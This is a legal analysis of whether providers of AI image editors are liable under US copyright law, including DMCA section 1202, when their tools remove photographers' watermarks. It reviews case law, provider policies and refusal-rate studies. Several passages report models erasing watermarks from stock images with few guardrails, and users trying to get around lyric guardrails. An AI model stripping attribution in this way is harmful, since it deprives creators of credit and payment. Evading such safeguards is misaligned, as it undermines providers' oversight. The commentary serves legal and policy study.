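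The leading authority on who performs an automated act is *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that customers would operate remotely from home, with the recordings stored on hard disks in Cablevision's own building. Film studios and television channels sued for direct infringement only, and Cablevision gave up any defence of fair use, so much of the case depended on who made the recordings. The trial judge, Denny Chin, decided that Cablevision did, because it owned and maintained the equipment, controlled what customers could record and had a continuing relationship with them.

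Judge Walker reversed that decision. He considered whose "volitional conduct" would cause "the copy to be made". Cablevision had designed and would run a system that existed only to produce copies, and a customer would order it to copy a particular programme. The person who presses the button on a home video recorder makes the recording, not the manufacturer or the machine's owner, and Walker saw no reason to treat Cablevision's customers differently.

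Chin had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that makes course packs for professors and is directly liable for the copies. Walker answered that a copy shop's customer makes a request to an employee, who then chooses to operate the machine. Cablevision's customer would give an order to a system that "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct". He thought Cablevision was more like a shop where customers pay to use the photocopier themselves.

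Walker took the idea from *Netcom*, a 1995 case in which a court in California refused to hold an internet provider directly liable when its computers automatically copied a customer's post. By 2019 the Second Circuit was calling volitional conduct a "prerequisite" for holding service providers liable for infringement, in a passage reproduced in CALI's *DMCA Safe Harbors*, a chapter of a copyright casebook.

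The volition requirement may matter less under section 1202. A person can infringe copyright without meaning to, and the *Netcom* judge required volition partly to soften that strict liability. Section 1202(b)(1) already requires intentional removal, so a court may see no need for a further limit. It would still have to decide whose act caused the removal, and Walker's reasoning is the obvious guide.

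### An editor that decides how to do the job

A provider that runs an AI editor on its own servers can argue that it has a stronger defense than Cablevision had. Walker conceded that Cablevision's choice of channels brought it closer to the copying than a copy shop whose customers bring in all the material. The editor's provider selects none of the pictures. The customer supplies the preview and asks for the change, and no employee sees either.

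The photographer would focus on what the editing tool does after the request. When a customer types "clean this up", the tool has to find the lettering, determine where it ends and generate the lawn underneath. The provider's model thus supplies a part of the picture that the customer neither had nor described, whereas a video recorder only copies the programme that the customer selected. The provider's role resembles that of the course pack shop, where the professor hands over the materials and the shop does the rest.

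Walker's reasoning is a problem for the photographer because he distinguished human employees from automatic systems, not simple machines from sophisticated ones. On his reasoning, the customer was the last person to decide anything. The photographer can reply that Walker was describing a system that obeys commands and had no occasion to consider one that interprets them. He also left open whether a company might contribute so much to an infringing copy that it is directly liable even though somebody else made it.

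The wording of the request should matter a lot. If the user circles the lettering and selects "erase", she has caused the removal, much as someone who presses "record" causes the recording. If she asks the tool to prepare the picture for a printed invitation and it erases the name without being told to, she never requested the removal. Apart from her request, the only human decisions behind it are those of the engineers who built the tool. She is even harder to blame if she asked for a brighter sky and the tool dropped the metadata.

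The Second Circuit's 2019 Polyvore decision gives some support for treating unrequested changes separately. Polyvore ran a website where people assembled collages from pictures they found online. The court sent back a direct infringement claim because there was evidence that Polyvore had made extra copies of photographs without a request from its users. A photographer could cite that ruling to argue that the provider caused the loss of her metadata, but she would still have to prove that the removal was intentional.

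The Supreme Court has never adopted the volition rule, and its decision in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) is hard to reconcile with it. Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers through tiny antennas, each activated only when a subscriber chose a programme. Six justices held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, mainly because it closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought within the Copyright Act in 1976. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the subscribers made the relevant choice. The majority relied so heavily on the history of cable television that the ruling offers little guidance on picture editors. Still, a provider can't assume that courts will always treat the customer who clicks as the one who acted.

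### A shopping assistant on Amazon

The Ninth Circuit considered a more modern division of work between user and tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an optional Assistant that can look for products on the user's behalf. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court found that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the user as well as those instructions.

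Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge did so because Amazon had not authorised the access, and its customers' permission was not enough.

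The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person, and the court considered the Assistant, "however advanced", a tool. The user's browser sent all the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The user had therefore accessed the site with the Assistant's help.

Section 1202(b) begins "No person shall", so a provider can argue from the text that its AI editor is a tool, not a person who can violate the statute. This argument would help against a photographer who claims that the model made an independent decision when it interpreted a request. But a company is legally a person, and calling the editor a tool does not settle whether the customer or the provider was using it.

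The Ninth Circuit settled that question by looking at which computer contacted Amazon. The same test would count against the provider of a hosted editor, because the customer's phone sends the preview and receives the result, while the provider's servers produce the file without the name. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that the outcome depended on how Perplexity built its product and warns developers not to treat the ruling as a safe harbour.

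The judges were also interpreting a criminal statute, and they worried that a broad reading would expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with an AI tool. That worry has less force under section 1202, which makes removal a crime only when it is wilful and for gain. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the court held only that Amazon was unlikely to win. The ruling would be most useful to a provider whose software edits the picture on the user's own device and fetches only instructions from a server.

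### Does the provider distribute the file it returns?

Even if the customer removed the name, the photographer could argue that the provider violated (b)(3) by distributing the clean picture to the customer. The DMCA does not define "distribute". In the newspapers' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York noted that other courts had required a sale or transfer of ownership, beyond mere public display. He thought it unclear whether a chatbot's answer met that test and did not decide the question.

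Stein dismissed the claims because the disputed answers were excerpts, while (b)(3) covers "works" and "copies of works". In his view, the defendant must have reproduced the work substantially or entirely. Otherwise anybody who posted a few block quotations from an article without its CMI might be liable. An edited preview easily meets this condition, since the customer gets back nearly the whole photograph.

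It is less clear whether the customer receives it through "distribution". The photographer would argue that the customer now has a file she can keep, print and sell, which is more than a display on a screen. The provider would reply that it only returned one picture to the person who had sent it. Copyright owners' ordinary right under section 106 covers distribution "to the public", but (b)(3) omits those words, so the photographer could argue that a single recipient is enough.

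The provider probably has the better argument. Every act listed in the treaty provision behind (b)(3), such as broadcasting, puts works into circulation, which returning a file privately does not do. The photographer would have a stronger case if the provider also put the picture in a gallery where strangers could download it.

### Can anyone be liable for another person's removal?

Section 1202 does not mention secondary liability, but one federal appeals court accepted it in *Gordon v. Nextel Communications and Mullen Advertising, Inc* (Merritt, 2003). The case concerned a Nextel television commercial set in a dentist's surgery, with two of Stephen Gordon's dental illustrations on the wall. A production company, Crossroads, had rented a poster of the illustrations from a prop house, then scanned and enlarged part of it without the copyright notice. Gordon sued Nextel and its advertising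 agency, but not Crossroads.

The Sixth Circuit held that Nextel and the agency could be vicariously liable for a removal they didn't know about if Gordon showed that they had the right and ability to supervise the conduct and an obvious and direct financial interest in it. Gordon lost because Crossroads' staff believed that the prop house had cleared the poster for use in commercials, and he had no evidence that the staff had reason to expect infringement.

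*Gordon* would help the wedding photographer because it lets her rely on the state of mind of the customer, who knows that she has not paid. The provider can supervise the customer in the sense that every request goes through its servers, but the photographer might have trouble proving that the provider has a financial interest in the infringement. When record companies sued the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' piracy, the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious liability verdict because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. The Supreme Court refused to review that part of the ruling. A provider that charges a flat monthly price for its editing tool could make the same argument, but one that charges for each watermark removed could not.

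Merritt did not explain why a rule about copyright infringement applies to section 1202, which creates a separate wrong with its own right to sue. The Supreme Court's opinion in Cox makes that omission more serious. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress ordinarily imposes secondary liability expressly, and that the Court was "loath to expand" the forms of it that older copyright cases had recognised. Those forms predate the Copyright Act of 1976, and Congress created section 1202 in 1998. Section 1202 already covers people who help others infringe, because it prohibits removals that "enable" or "facilitate" infringement. Secondary liability would extend it to people who help with those removals.

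In *Meyer v. Holley*, a 2003 housing discrimination case, however, the Supreme Court presumed that Congress expects the ordinary rules of vicarious liability to apply when it creates a new civil wrong. An employer whose retoucher erases a photographer's name at work would therefore probably be liable. But an AI editor's customer does not work for the provider, and Merritt acknowledged that copyright's version of vicarious liability goes beyond employment. After *Cox*, a court outside the Sixth Circuit could reasonably decline to follow him.

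### From Betamax to Cox

The photographer can also sue the provider for contributing to the customer's copyright infringement, which avoids the doubt about section 1202. Contributory liability applies to someone who causes or assists another person's infringement, and the Supreme Court has defined it in three cases about technology.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder over home taping. Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs (Week 11)* recounts that the recorder was mainly used to record programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use, and that there was no evidence Sony had wanted its customers to infringe. The Court held that selling a machine capable of substantial lawful use does not make the seller liable. The file-sharing software in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) also had lawful uses, but its distributors had promoted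 it for piracy. The Court held that a company is liable if it actively encourages infringement.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made these the only two routes. Over about two years, the record companies' monitoring service sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy. Cox warned and suspended customers, but it terminated only 32 for infringement, according to the record companies, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

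Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, reversed. He wrote that to be liable, a provider must have intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. It is not enough that the provider knew some customers would infringe and did too little to stop them.

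Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. Under her approach, a court can infer intent when a company helps despite knowing that a specific wrong is substantially certain to follow. Cox lacked that knowledge because each notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or a neighbour might share.

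The provider of an AI editor has far more information than Cox did. Its servers receive the marked picture, the customer's written request, and the account they came from. This information would carry considerable weight under Sotomayor's approach, but under the majority's rule, even extensive knowledge does not establish intent.

### What is left of contributory liability?

A general-purpose editor is capable of substantial lawful use, so its provider is safe under *Cox* unless it encourages infringement. Even a product that only removes watermarks has some lawful customers, such as photographers replacing an old logo. Sony won the Betamax case even though the lower court had found that infringement was the machine's major or most conspicuous use. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to prove that a watermark remover is tailored to infringement merely by showing that most of its customers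 use it to infringe.

Inducement is the better claim against such a product. In *Grokster*, the companies had advertised to users of earlier piracy services, built no filters and earned more as people used the software more. An advertisement that shows a stock agency preview with its watermark removed would be similar evidence of inducement, and it also helps to prove knowledge under section 1202(b). But a contributory infringement claim is about infringement. The slogan "Remove any watermark" openly encourages removal but encourages infringement only by implication.

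Before *Cox*, some trial judges were more generous to plaintiffs. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the newspapers' contributory claims against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed because the companies had reason to know that users were getting infringing articles out of ChatGPT. He thought the Betamax case was different because Sony had no further contact with its customers after the sale and had not built its machine out of the plaintiffs' works.

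Stein's reasoning is now difficult to defend. It treated knowledge combined with a material contribution as a third route to liability, a standard that the *Cox* majority seemingly rejected, according to Ochoa (2026) in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Stein also cited an earlier Fourth Circuit ruling against Cox, which had established the rule that the Supreme Court overturned. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), Arnold & Porter predicts "profound implications" for a wide range of online businesses.

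The change also weakens part of the reasoning in *Cartoon Network*. Walker accepted a narrow rule on direct liability partly because contributory liability "stands ready to provide adequate protection". He thought Cablevision's control and its continuing relationship with customers were more relevant to contributory liability. Since *Cox*, neither fact is enough to establish contributory liability, so a photographer can argue that courts should widen direct liability to compensate.

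A provider would answer that Walker used this point only to reinforce a conclusion he had already reached, and that lower courts should not undo the Supreme Court's decision by relabelling the claim. That answer is good in an infringement case but less convincing under section 1202(b)(1), where the word "intentionally" already protects a company whose machines merely follow customers' instructions.

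### Section 1202 has no ban on tools

Section 1201, the ban on breaking technical measures such as encryption, also prohibits making or supplying a tool for defeating controls on who can open or copy a work. A tool is unlawful if its maker designed it primarily for that purpose, if it has only limited commercial significance otherwise, or if the supplier markets it for that purpose. A plaintiff can sue the supplier without identifying a customer who used the tool.

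These rules are much stricter than *Cox*. A program with many lawful uses may still be unlawful if its designers intended it mainly for circumvention. This risk led Yout, whose software lets people download audio and video from streaming sites, to seek a court declaration that its software does not violate section 1201. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the suit, *Yout, LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc.*, in 2022.

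Section 1201 prohibits making or selling tools designed to circumvent technological protections on copyrighted works, but section 1202 has no equivalent ban on tools for removing copyright management information. Congress passed the two sections together, so the difference looks deliberate. A company that sells a watermark remover for customers to run themselves may therefore not be liable under section 1202, unless courts accept secondary liability.

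### Could a watermark count as a lock?

A photographer could avoid this gap if her watermark were itself a technical measure under section 1201. The statute defines an access control as a measure that requires "information, or a process or a treatment", applied with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A name across a wedding preview doesn't control access in this way, because anyone who opens the file can see the picture.

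An AI editor replaces the lettering with generated imagery, without recovering the part of the picture behind it or accessing the photographer's clean file. This weakens any argument by the photographer that the lettering blocks access to that part of the picture.

A copy control is a measure that "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits the exercise of a right" of the copyright owner. The photographer's best argument is that her name limits copying because nobody wants to print a preview with letters across the bride. But any computer can still copy the marked file, and the name only makes the copy less attractive. If that were enough, a printed copyright notice would also be a technical measure, and Congress would have had little reason to write a separate section about copyright management information (CMI).

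A hidden watermark can restrict how people use a work if a machine responds to it. Some Blu-ray players, for example, check a film's soundtrack for a hidden signal and mute the sound if they find it on an unauthorised copy. Because the signal helps restrict use of the film, a tool for erasing it might well violate section 1201. A hidden code that only helps an agency trace its pictures does not restrict their use. Section 1201 does not generally require manufacturers to design products that respond to a particular technical measure, so an AI editor does not violate it merely by ignoring a code in an upload.

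### Hosting and user terms

Section 512 of the DMCA protects online services from damages for infringing material that users store on their systems. To qualify for this safe harbour, a service must, among other conditions, remove material quickly once it learns of the infringement and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A provider that runs a public gallery of edited pictures could use this defence if a photographer sued it for copyright infringement over a picture a customer posted there.

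The safe harbour is much less useful for the editing itself, because it covers infringement "by reason of the storage" of material at a user's direction, and an editing tool changes the work whether or not the provider keeps the file. A provider could argue that editing is similar to the automatic conversion of uploads into other formats, for which courts have let video sites keep the defence. But conversion helps other people view what the user has stored, while editing changes the work.

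The section 512 safe harbour limits liability for "infringement of copyright", and removing CMI is a different violation. On its wording, the safe harbour gives no defence to a claim under section 1202, even for a picture in the gallery. A hosting service can still defeat such a claim on other grounds. In *Harrington v. Pinterest, Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a photographer's section 1202(b) claim and his contributory infringement claim.

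Thomas pointed out in *Cox* that failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a provider. Sotomayor complained that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete for internet providers, since they now face little secondary liability. A provider accused of *direct* infringement still has reason to seek its protection.

Providers can also require users to promise that they have the rights to whatever they upload. This promise binds the user and may let the provider recover its losses from that user, but it does not affect the photographer's rights, because the photographer never agreed to it. A false promise does not give the provider the copyright owner's authority, though it could make it harder to prove that the provider knew the user lacked that authority.

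Cox's contract also prohibited infringement, but Thomas relied on Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations to explain why it had not induced infringement. Terms of use will not help a provider much if its advertisements encourage what the terms forbid.

The photographer can also have customers agree by contract not to alter unpaid previews. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still enforce its own terms, even though its hacking claim was likely to fail. The photographer's contract gives her a claim against her customer, but not against a provider that never signed it.

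### Models that run on the user's own computer

Some developers publish a trained model for anyone to download. When a customer runs one on her laptop, the developer receives neither the preview nor a request, and it writes no file. Under *Cartoon Network*, the customer has clearly removed the name herself. The developer is in much the same position as Sony, whose only contact with Betamax owners was at the sale. Because the developer cannot supervise its customers, vicarious liability also fails.

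Stein gave two reasons for distinguishing the Betamax case. One, the developer's continuing relationship with users, disappears when they run the model themselves. The other, that the developer built its product from copyrighted works, may still be true but does not fit an editing tool. Stein relied on a 1911 case in which the producer of an infringing film of *Ben Hur* supplied it to the people who arranged for cinemas to show it, whereas the customer of an editing tool supplies the photograph.

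Someone who retrains a downloaded model on pairs of marked and clean pictures and publishes it as a watermark remover takes a greater risk than the original developer. The choice of training data is some evidence of the product's purpose, and the description on the download page may amount to inducement. A company that runs a downloaded model as a website provides a hosted editor, and it faces the same arguments about direct liability as any other company that does so. The original developer is then one step further from the customer.

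These rules favour developers that give up control of their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can inspect requests and block some of them, but it could face a claim of direct liability because those servers also produce the file without the mark. If it publishes the model instead, it cannot block any requests, and a photographer would probably have to prove that it encouraged infringement.

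## Does refusing to remove watermarks lower a provider's exposure?

In March 2025 Google gave developers in every region free access to an experimental, image-editing version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Users on X and Reddit soon reported that it erased watermarks from stock photographs, including those of Getty Images. Sherrer (2025), in *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos*, wrote that the model filled in the space behind the watermark convincingly but did not always work well on very large or transparent ones. The model also added Gemini's own mark, a small blue diamond, to the corner of the finished picture.

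Gizmodo's *Google's New AI Model Can Remove Watermarks From Images* points out that many apps could already delete objects from photographs and fill the gaps, and that Adobe and Apple offered such tools. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *People Are Using Google's New AI Model To Remove Watermarks From Images*, was more concerned that Google's model appeared to have few guardrails.

The evidence that Gemini could remove watermarks came from users' examples, which at least one outlet could not reproduce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks*, Gemini failed on several of the same images and replied that it could not edit images directly. Gemini could in fact edit images, so the reply is poor evidence that Google had built a copyright safeguard.

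Sherrer contrasted Gemini with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not allow watermark removal. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave up little by refusing a task their models could not have done well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only text, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's own image generator until the following week.

A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that using the company's tools to infringe copyright violates its terms of service, and that Google was "monitoring closely", as with all experimental releases. Google had also labelled the feature "not for production use". Section 1202 has no exception for experimental software, so the label would not help much in court. The monitoring could help a plaintiff, because Google would learn from it how often people ask the editor to remove watermarks.

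Google has since replaced the model. Researchers have tested some later image editors for safety, but not with requests to remove watermarks. Google's written policy on prohibited uses still dates from December 2024, three months before the episode.

### Rules for customers and rules for models

The use policies of Google, OpenAI and Adobe rely on general rules about intellectual property and do not mention photographers' watermarks. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids generating or distributing content that violates other people's intellectual property rights. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to infringe such rights. Both companies also prohibit users from circumventing safeguards.

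Adobe's (2026) guidelines for its generative AI features are stricter about uploads. They prohibit uploading content that violates third-party rights, such as an input image that contains someone else's copyrighted content. The wedding customer may therefore break Adobe's rules by uploading the preview, before she asks for any change.

Adobe and OpenAI are more specific about their own marks. Adobe forbids users to remove or alter Content Credentials, the provenance data it attaches to show that somebody used AI to make or edit a file. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers of its synthetic voice tool to intentionally remove OpenAI's indicators of AI origin. A photographer's lawyer could point out that both companies have written rules against removing their own marks, but neither company owes the photographer such a rule.

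OpenAI also publishes rules for its models. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Respect creators and their rights" among them, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, shows that OpenAI kept it. This kind of rule is better evidence for a provider than a use policy because it shows what the company tried to make its own product do, rather than what it told customers they may not do.

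The companies can also check on their users. Google's support page on enforcement, also called Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, says that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse. Its examples include fraud and privacy violations but not copyright infringement. Adobe says it may review prompts, uploads and results, by machine or by hand. Neither company could easily argue that it couldn't find out what people do with its editor.

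OpenAI also promises in its terms to cover claims that a business customer's use of an output infringes intellectual property rights. The promise does not apply if the customer ignored or disabled safety features, should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or had no right to use the input. It also excludes beta services. A magazine that removed the watermark from a preview it had not paid for would therefore have to pay for its own defence. Even if a customer had a valid licence, the promise might not cover a claim under section 1202 alone, because removing CMI is a different wrong from infringement.

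### How often do models refuse?

Several research groups have measured how models respond to related requests. The studies below did not include requests to remove a watermark, and the models tested are now several generations old, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether copyright notices affect how models that can read images respond to requests. They showed 12 models pictures of text from books, news articles, song lyrics and software documentation, and asked the models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate it. Some of the 50,000 test cases had no notice, and the others had one in the image or in the accompanying text. The table gives average refusal rates for the four commercial models. The last two columns show results for a notice specific to the work instead of a bare "All rights reserved".

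| Model | No notice | Notice in the accompanying text | Notice inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7% | 28% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 1% |

The last column shows the condition closest to a watermark, a notice inside the image. The notice made Claude refuse about three times as often but made no difference to GPT-4o or Gemini, so it did not reliably affect whether these models refused. The study also counts every repetition or translation as infringement, although somebody with a licence could lawfully ask for either, so a high score is better evidence that a model is cautious than that its refusals are right.

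In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image editors on 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, pairing each with nine instructions. The unsafe pictures covered 11 categories, such as violence and sexual content, but not copyright. Google's editor blocked 87.1% of the instructions with a harmful purpose and OpenAI's blocked 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral and only the picture was unsafe, the rates fell to 24.2% and 22.4%, so blocking depended mainly on the wording of the request.

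An editor that works this way would have particular trouble with watermarks, because a photographer who wants to remove her old logo and a customer who has not paid for a photo may type the same sentence. The two cases differ only in the picture and the person's rights to it.

The open models that researchers ran on their own computers refused no requests. These were Alibaba's Qwen editor, tested by Yang and colleagues, and three image generators, which Sony's AI laboratory tested in March 2026 on characters, celebrities and logos (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*). Among the 11 commercial models in the Sony study, refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Every model received the same prompts, so the difference comes from the companies' systems.

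### What a refusal changes in a lawsuit

Section 1202 does not require a provider to refuse any request, and it gives no immunity to a provider that does. Refusing changes a provider's exposure only through its effect on the ordinary elements of a claim.

If the editor refuses to remove the wedding photographer's name, nobody has removed any copyright management information (CMI), and there is no picture without it to distribute. She has no claim against the provider over that request, whatever the customer intended. But the refusal doesn't protect the provider if the editor drops metadata during a later edit.

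Consistently refusing these requests also helps a provider when its system fails. Suppose an AI image editor refuses 95 of every 100 requests to remove a photographer's name and carries out the other five. A photographer whose preview was among the five can prove the removal, but the provider can answer that it was against the company's instructions, which makes it hard to call intentional. The practice is also evidence against any claim that the company encouraged infringement.

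A photographer who finds a copy without its watermark online often cannot tell which tool made it. A provider that nearly always refuses to remove watermarks could also use that practice to argue that the customer used somebody else's tool, because the Federal Rules of Evidence let a company use its routine practice to show how it probably acted on a particular occasion.

A written rule has much less value if the provider does not enforce it. Google's terms already prohibited infringement in March 2025, when users reported that its model was erasing watermarks.

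### The guardrail ruling in *Concord v. Anthropic*

A safeguard can also help a plaintiff, because a company that operates one learns what its users are asking for. Judge Eumi Lee accepted an argument of this kind in October 2025, in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) addresses the publishers' claim that Anthropic contributed to infringement by Claude users before it turns to CMI.

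As Lee understood the law at the time, the publishers had to show that Anthropic knew about users' infringement and either induced it or materially contributed to it. Anthropic disputed only the knowledge. The publishers offered five arguments, and Lee needed just one of them, which concerned the "guardrails" that limit Claude's output of lyrics. It consisted of four allegations:

- Anthropic adopted guardrails before the suit because it had found specific instances of Claude producing the publishers' lyrics.
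- While developing and improving them, it collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, including such lyrics.
- Each time a prompt containing the lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic became aware of that prompt.
- When it studied how people used Claude, it examined efforts to avoid the guardrails and cases in which they had failed and Claude had produced infringing text.

Lee wrote that, on these allegations, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement" by Claude's users. Because the publishers had met that demanding standard, she did not decide whether "reason to know" would have been enough. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true". Lee replied that she had to accept them for now and that the facts could come up again later.

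The publishers relied on what Anthropic allegedly collected and studied while running its guardrails, so a company whose filter kept no records would present a different case. The order does not find that Anthropic knew about anyone's infringement, and it does not treat having a filter as proof of knowledge.

The allegations also differ in strength. If a guardrail works, Claude produces no lyrics, so an alert shows that somebody wanted them but not that anybody infringed. The allegations about Claude's outputs come much closer to showing knowledge of infringement. Lee considered all four allegations together and did not say how much each one contributed.

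Lee also let the publishers' claim of vicarious infringement continue. Anthropic had objected only that it had no direct financial interest in users' infringement. She pointed to the allegation that the company gets paid each time a user requests the lyrics, and again when Claude generates them.

Five months later, *Cox* removed much of the support for the ruling on contributory infringement, but guardrail records could still matter under section 1202(b). If a provider's filter had blocked thousands of attempts to remove watermarks from unpaid previews, a photographer could use the filter's records to argue that the removals it missed were also likely to aid infringement. Lee did not use the records that way, because she decided the CMI claim without considering infringement by users.

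### Does this penalise caution?

A developer might reasonably complain that a careful company creates evidence against itself, while a company with no filter receives no alerts and has nothing to hand over in a lawsuit. A filter that blocks an agency's watermark also needs some description of that watermark, so a provider that has built one can hardly claim that it had never heard of the agency. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar point about Spider-Man, explaining that a system probably has to contain information about him to avoid showing him to users.

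Nobody can sue a provider over knowledge alone. An editor that blocks 95 out of 100 removal requests leaves five removals to sue over, perhaps with good evidence of what the company knew, compared with 100 if it had no filter. The provider is better off with the filter unless that evidence increases the exposure from each claim many times over.

A company that avoids filters may still learn from photographers' letters and journalists' stories that people are removing watermarks with its tool. After March 2025, Google could not plausibly have denied knowing that people were using Gemini on stock agencies' previews, whether or not it had a filter.

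Not having a filter can also count against a company. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) predicted that courts might expect AI services to respond to notices from copyright owners roughly as hosting sites do. A service that did not seem to make a good-faith effort might then look as if it intended to induce infringement. *Cox* has weakened this prediction, but the lack of a filter could still support other evidence of intent, as it did in *Grokster*.

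If a company adds a safety measure after something goes wrong, the rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using that measure to prove that the company was at fault before. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as showing that the measure was feasible if the company denies it, and lawyers could argue over whether proving knowledge is one of them. The rule does not cover a filter that was already running when the tool removed the attribution at issue.

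These answers address most of the complaint, but not the case of a company that studies its filter's failures and cannot fix them quickly. A careful provider should do this research, but it produces dated records showing that people in the company knew removals were continuing. In 2005 Congress addressed a similar problem in medicine by making certain internal reports on patient safety confidential and, with some exceptions, unusable in court. It has done nothing comparable for section 1202. A provider's best protection is to repair what it can, as CoreLogic did.

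### Filters that recognise only some marks

A stock agency puts the same watermark on millions of previews, which gives developers many examples for training a detector. The agency also has lawyers, and developers know its name. The wedding photographer's lettering may appear on only a few hundred pictures, in a font she chose. A filter built around well-known marks would stop the customer from removing Getty's watermark but not the photographer's.

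The available evidence suggests that a subject's fame makes a modest difference to how often models refuse requests. Hoag and colleagues gave each of 14 models 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. On average, the models refused requests for the more popular subjects only about 1.2 times as often as requests for the less popular ones. The type of subject mattered more, and even some of the strictest filters on the market rarely blocked logos. Two Amazon models and one Runway model refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, but no more than 2% of the prompts about logos.

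The study covered pictures generated from text, not edits to existing ones, and Sony has an interest in the subject as a large owner of film, game and music rights. The study also states that its results do not measure legal risk. But the gap over logos is large enough that a small photographer should not assume a strict filter protects her work.

A filter that protects some watermarks but not others does not by itself violate section 1202. The photographer could argue that the provider understood what lettering across a preview is for, because it had trained its system not to remove the agencies' watermarks. This would be some evidence that the provider had reason to expect infringement. The provider would reply that its system did not recognise her mark, so the removal was an oversight, and that *Cox* does not require it to protect everybody. The oversight argument is weaker if the customer's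 request mentioned a watermark, since the system then did not need to recognise the mark itself.

The provider could cover more photographers by looking for any name or notice laid across a picture instead of a list of known marks. It could also compare uploads with a register of fingerprints that photographers supply. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* discusses a similar technique called perceptual hashing, which computes a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. It concludes that this would solve only part of the problem for generative models, whose outputs can resemble a work in many ways. The technique should suit an editing tool better because the user uploads the original preview, but it works only for photographers who have registered their pictures.

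### One request to four providers

Suppose the wedding customer, who has not paid, uploads the preview to four editors that run on their providers' servers and asks each to remove the lettering. Courts have not decided such a case, so this comparison applies the rules for knowledge and responsibility as they stood in December 2026.

| Provider's practice | Does its tool remove the name? | Evidence about knowledge and intent | Effect on a customer who has permission |
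|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | Hardly matters, since nobody removed anything | She needs another tool or a clean file |
| Asks whether she owns or has licensed the picture | Only if she says yes | Shows some care, but also that the tool noticed the mark | She answers a question |
| Complies without comment | Yes | Depends on its records, complaints and design | None |
| Advertises watermark removal and complies | Yes | The advertisements may help to prove both | None |

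A provider that always refuses has almost no exposure from this request. The hardest comparison is between a provider that asks and one that complies without comment.

If the customer falsely says she has a licence, the provider can argue that it had no reasonable grounds to expect infringement, because it asked about the specific picture and received a plausible answer. Her answer is better evidence than a general promise in the terms of use, which few people read. It also makes it easier to argue that she, not the provider, decided to remove the name.

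Asking customers whether they have the rights to an image can become a formality. If the watermark names a stock agency and the customer says she took the photograph herself, the provider has reason to doubt her. If the provider's own figures show that almost everyone says yes, including people who upload many different photographers' work on the same day, a court may give the answers very little weight. The provider is then left with a record that its system detected the watermark, which a provider that never asked may not have.

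On balance, asking should lower the risk. A provider that removes watermarks without asking may still have a defence under *Stevens*, but it cannot show that it did anything to separate lawful removals from unlawful ones.

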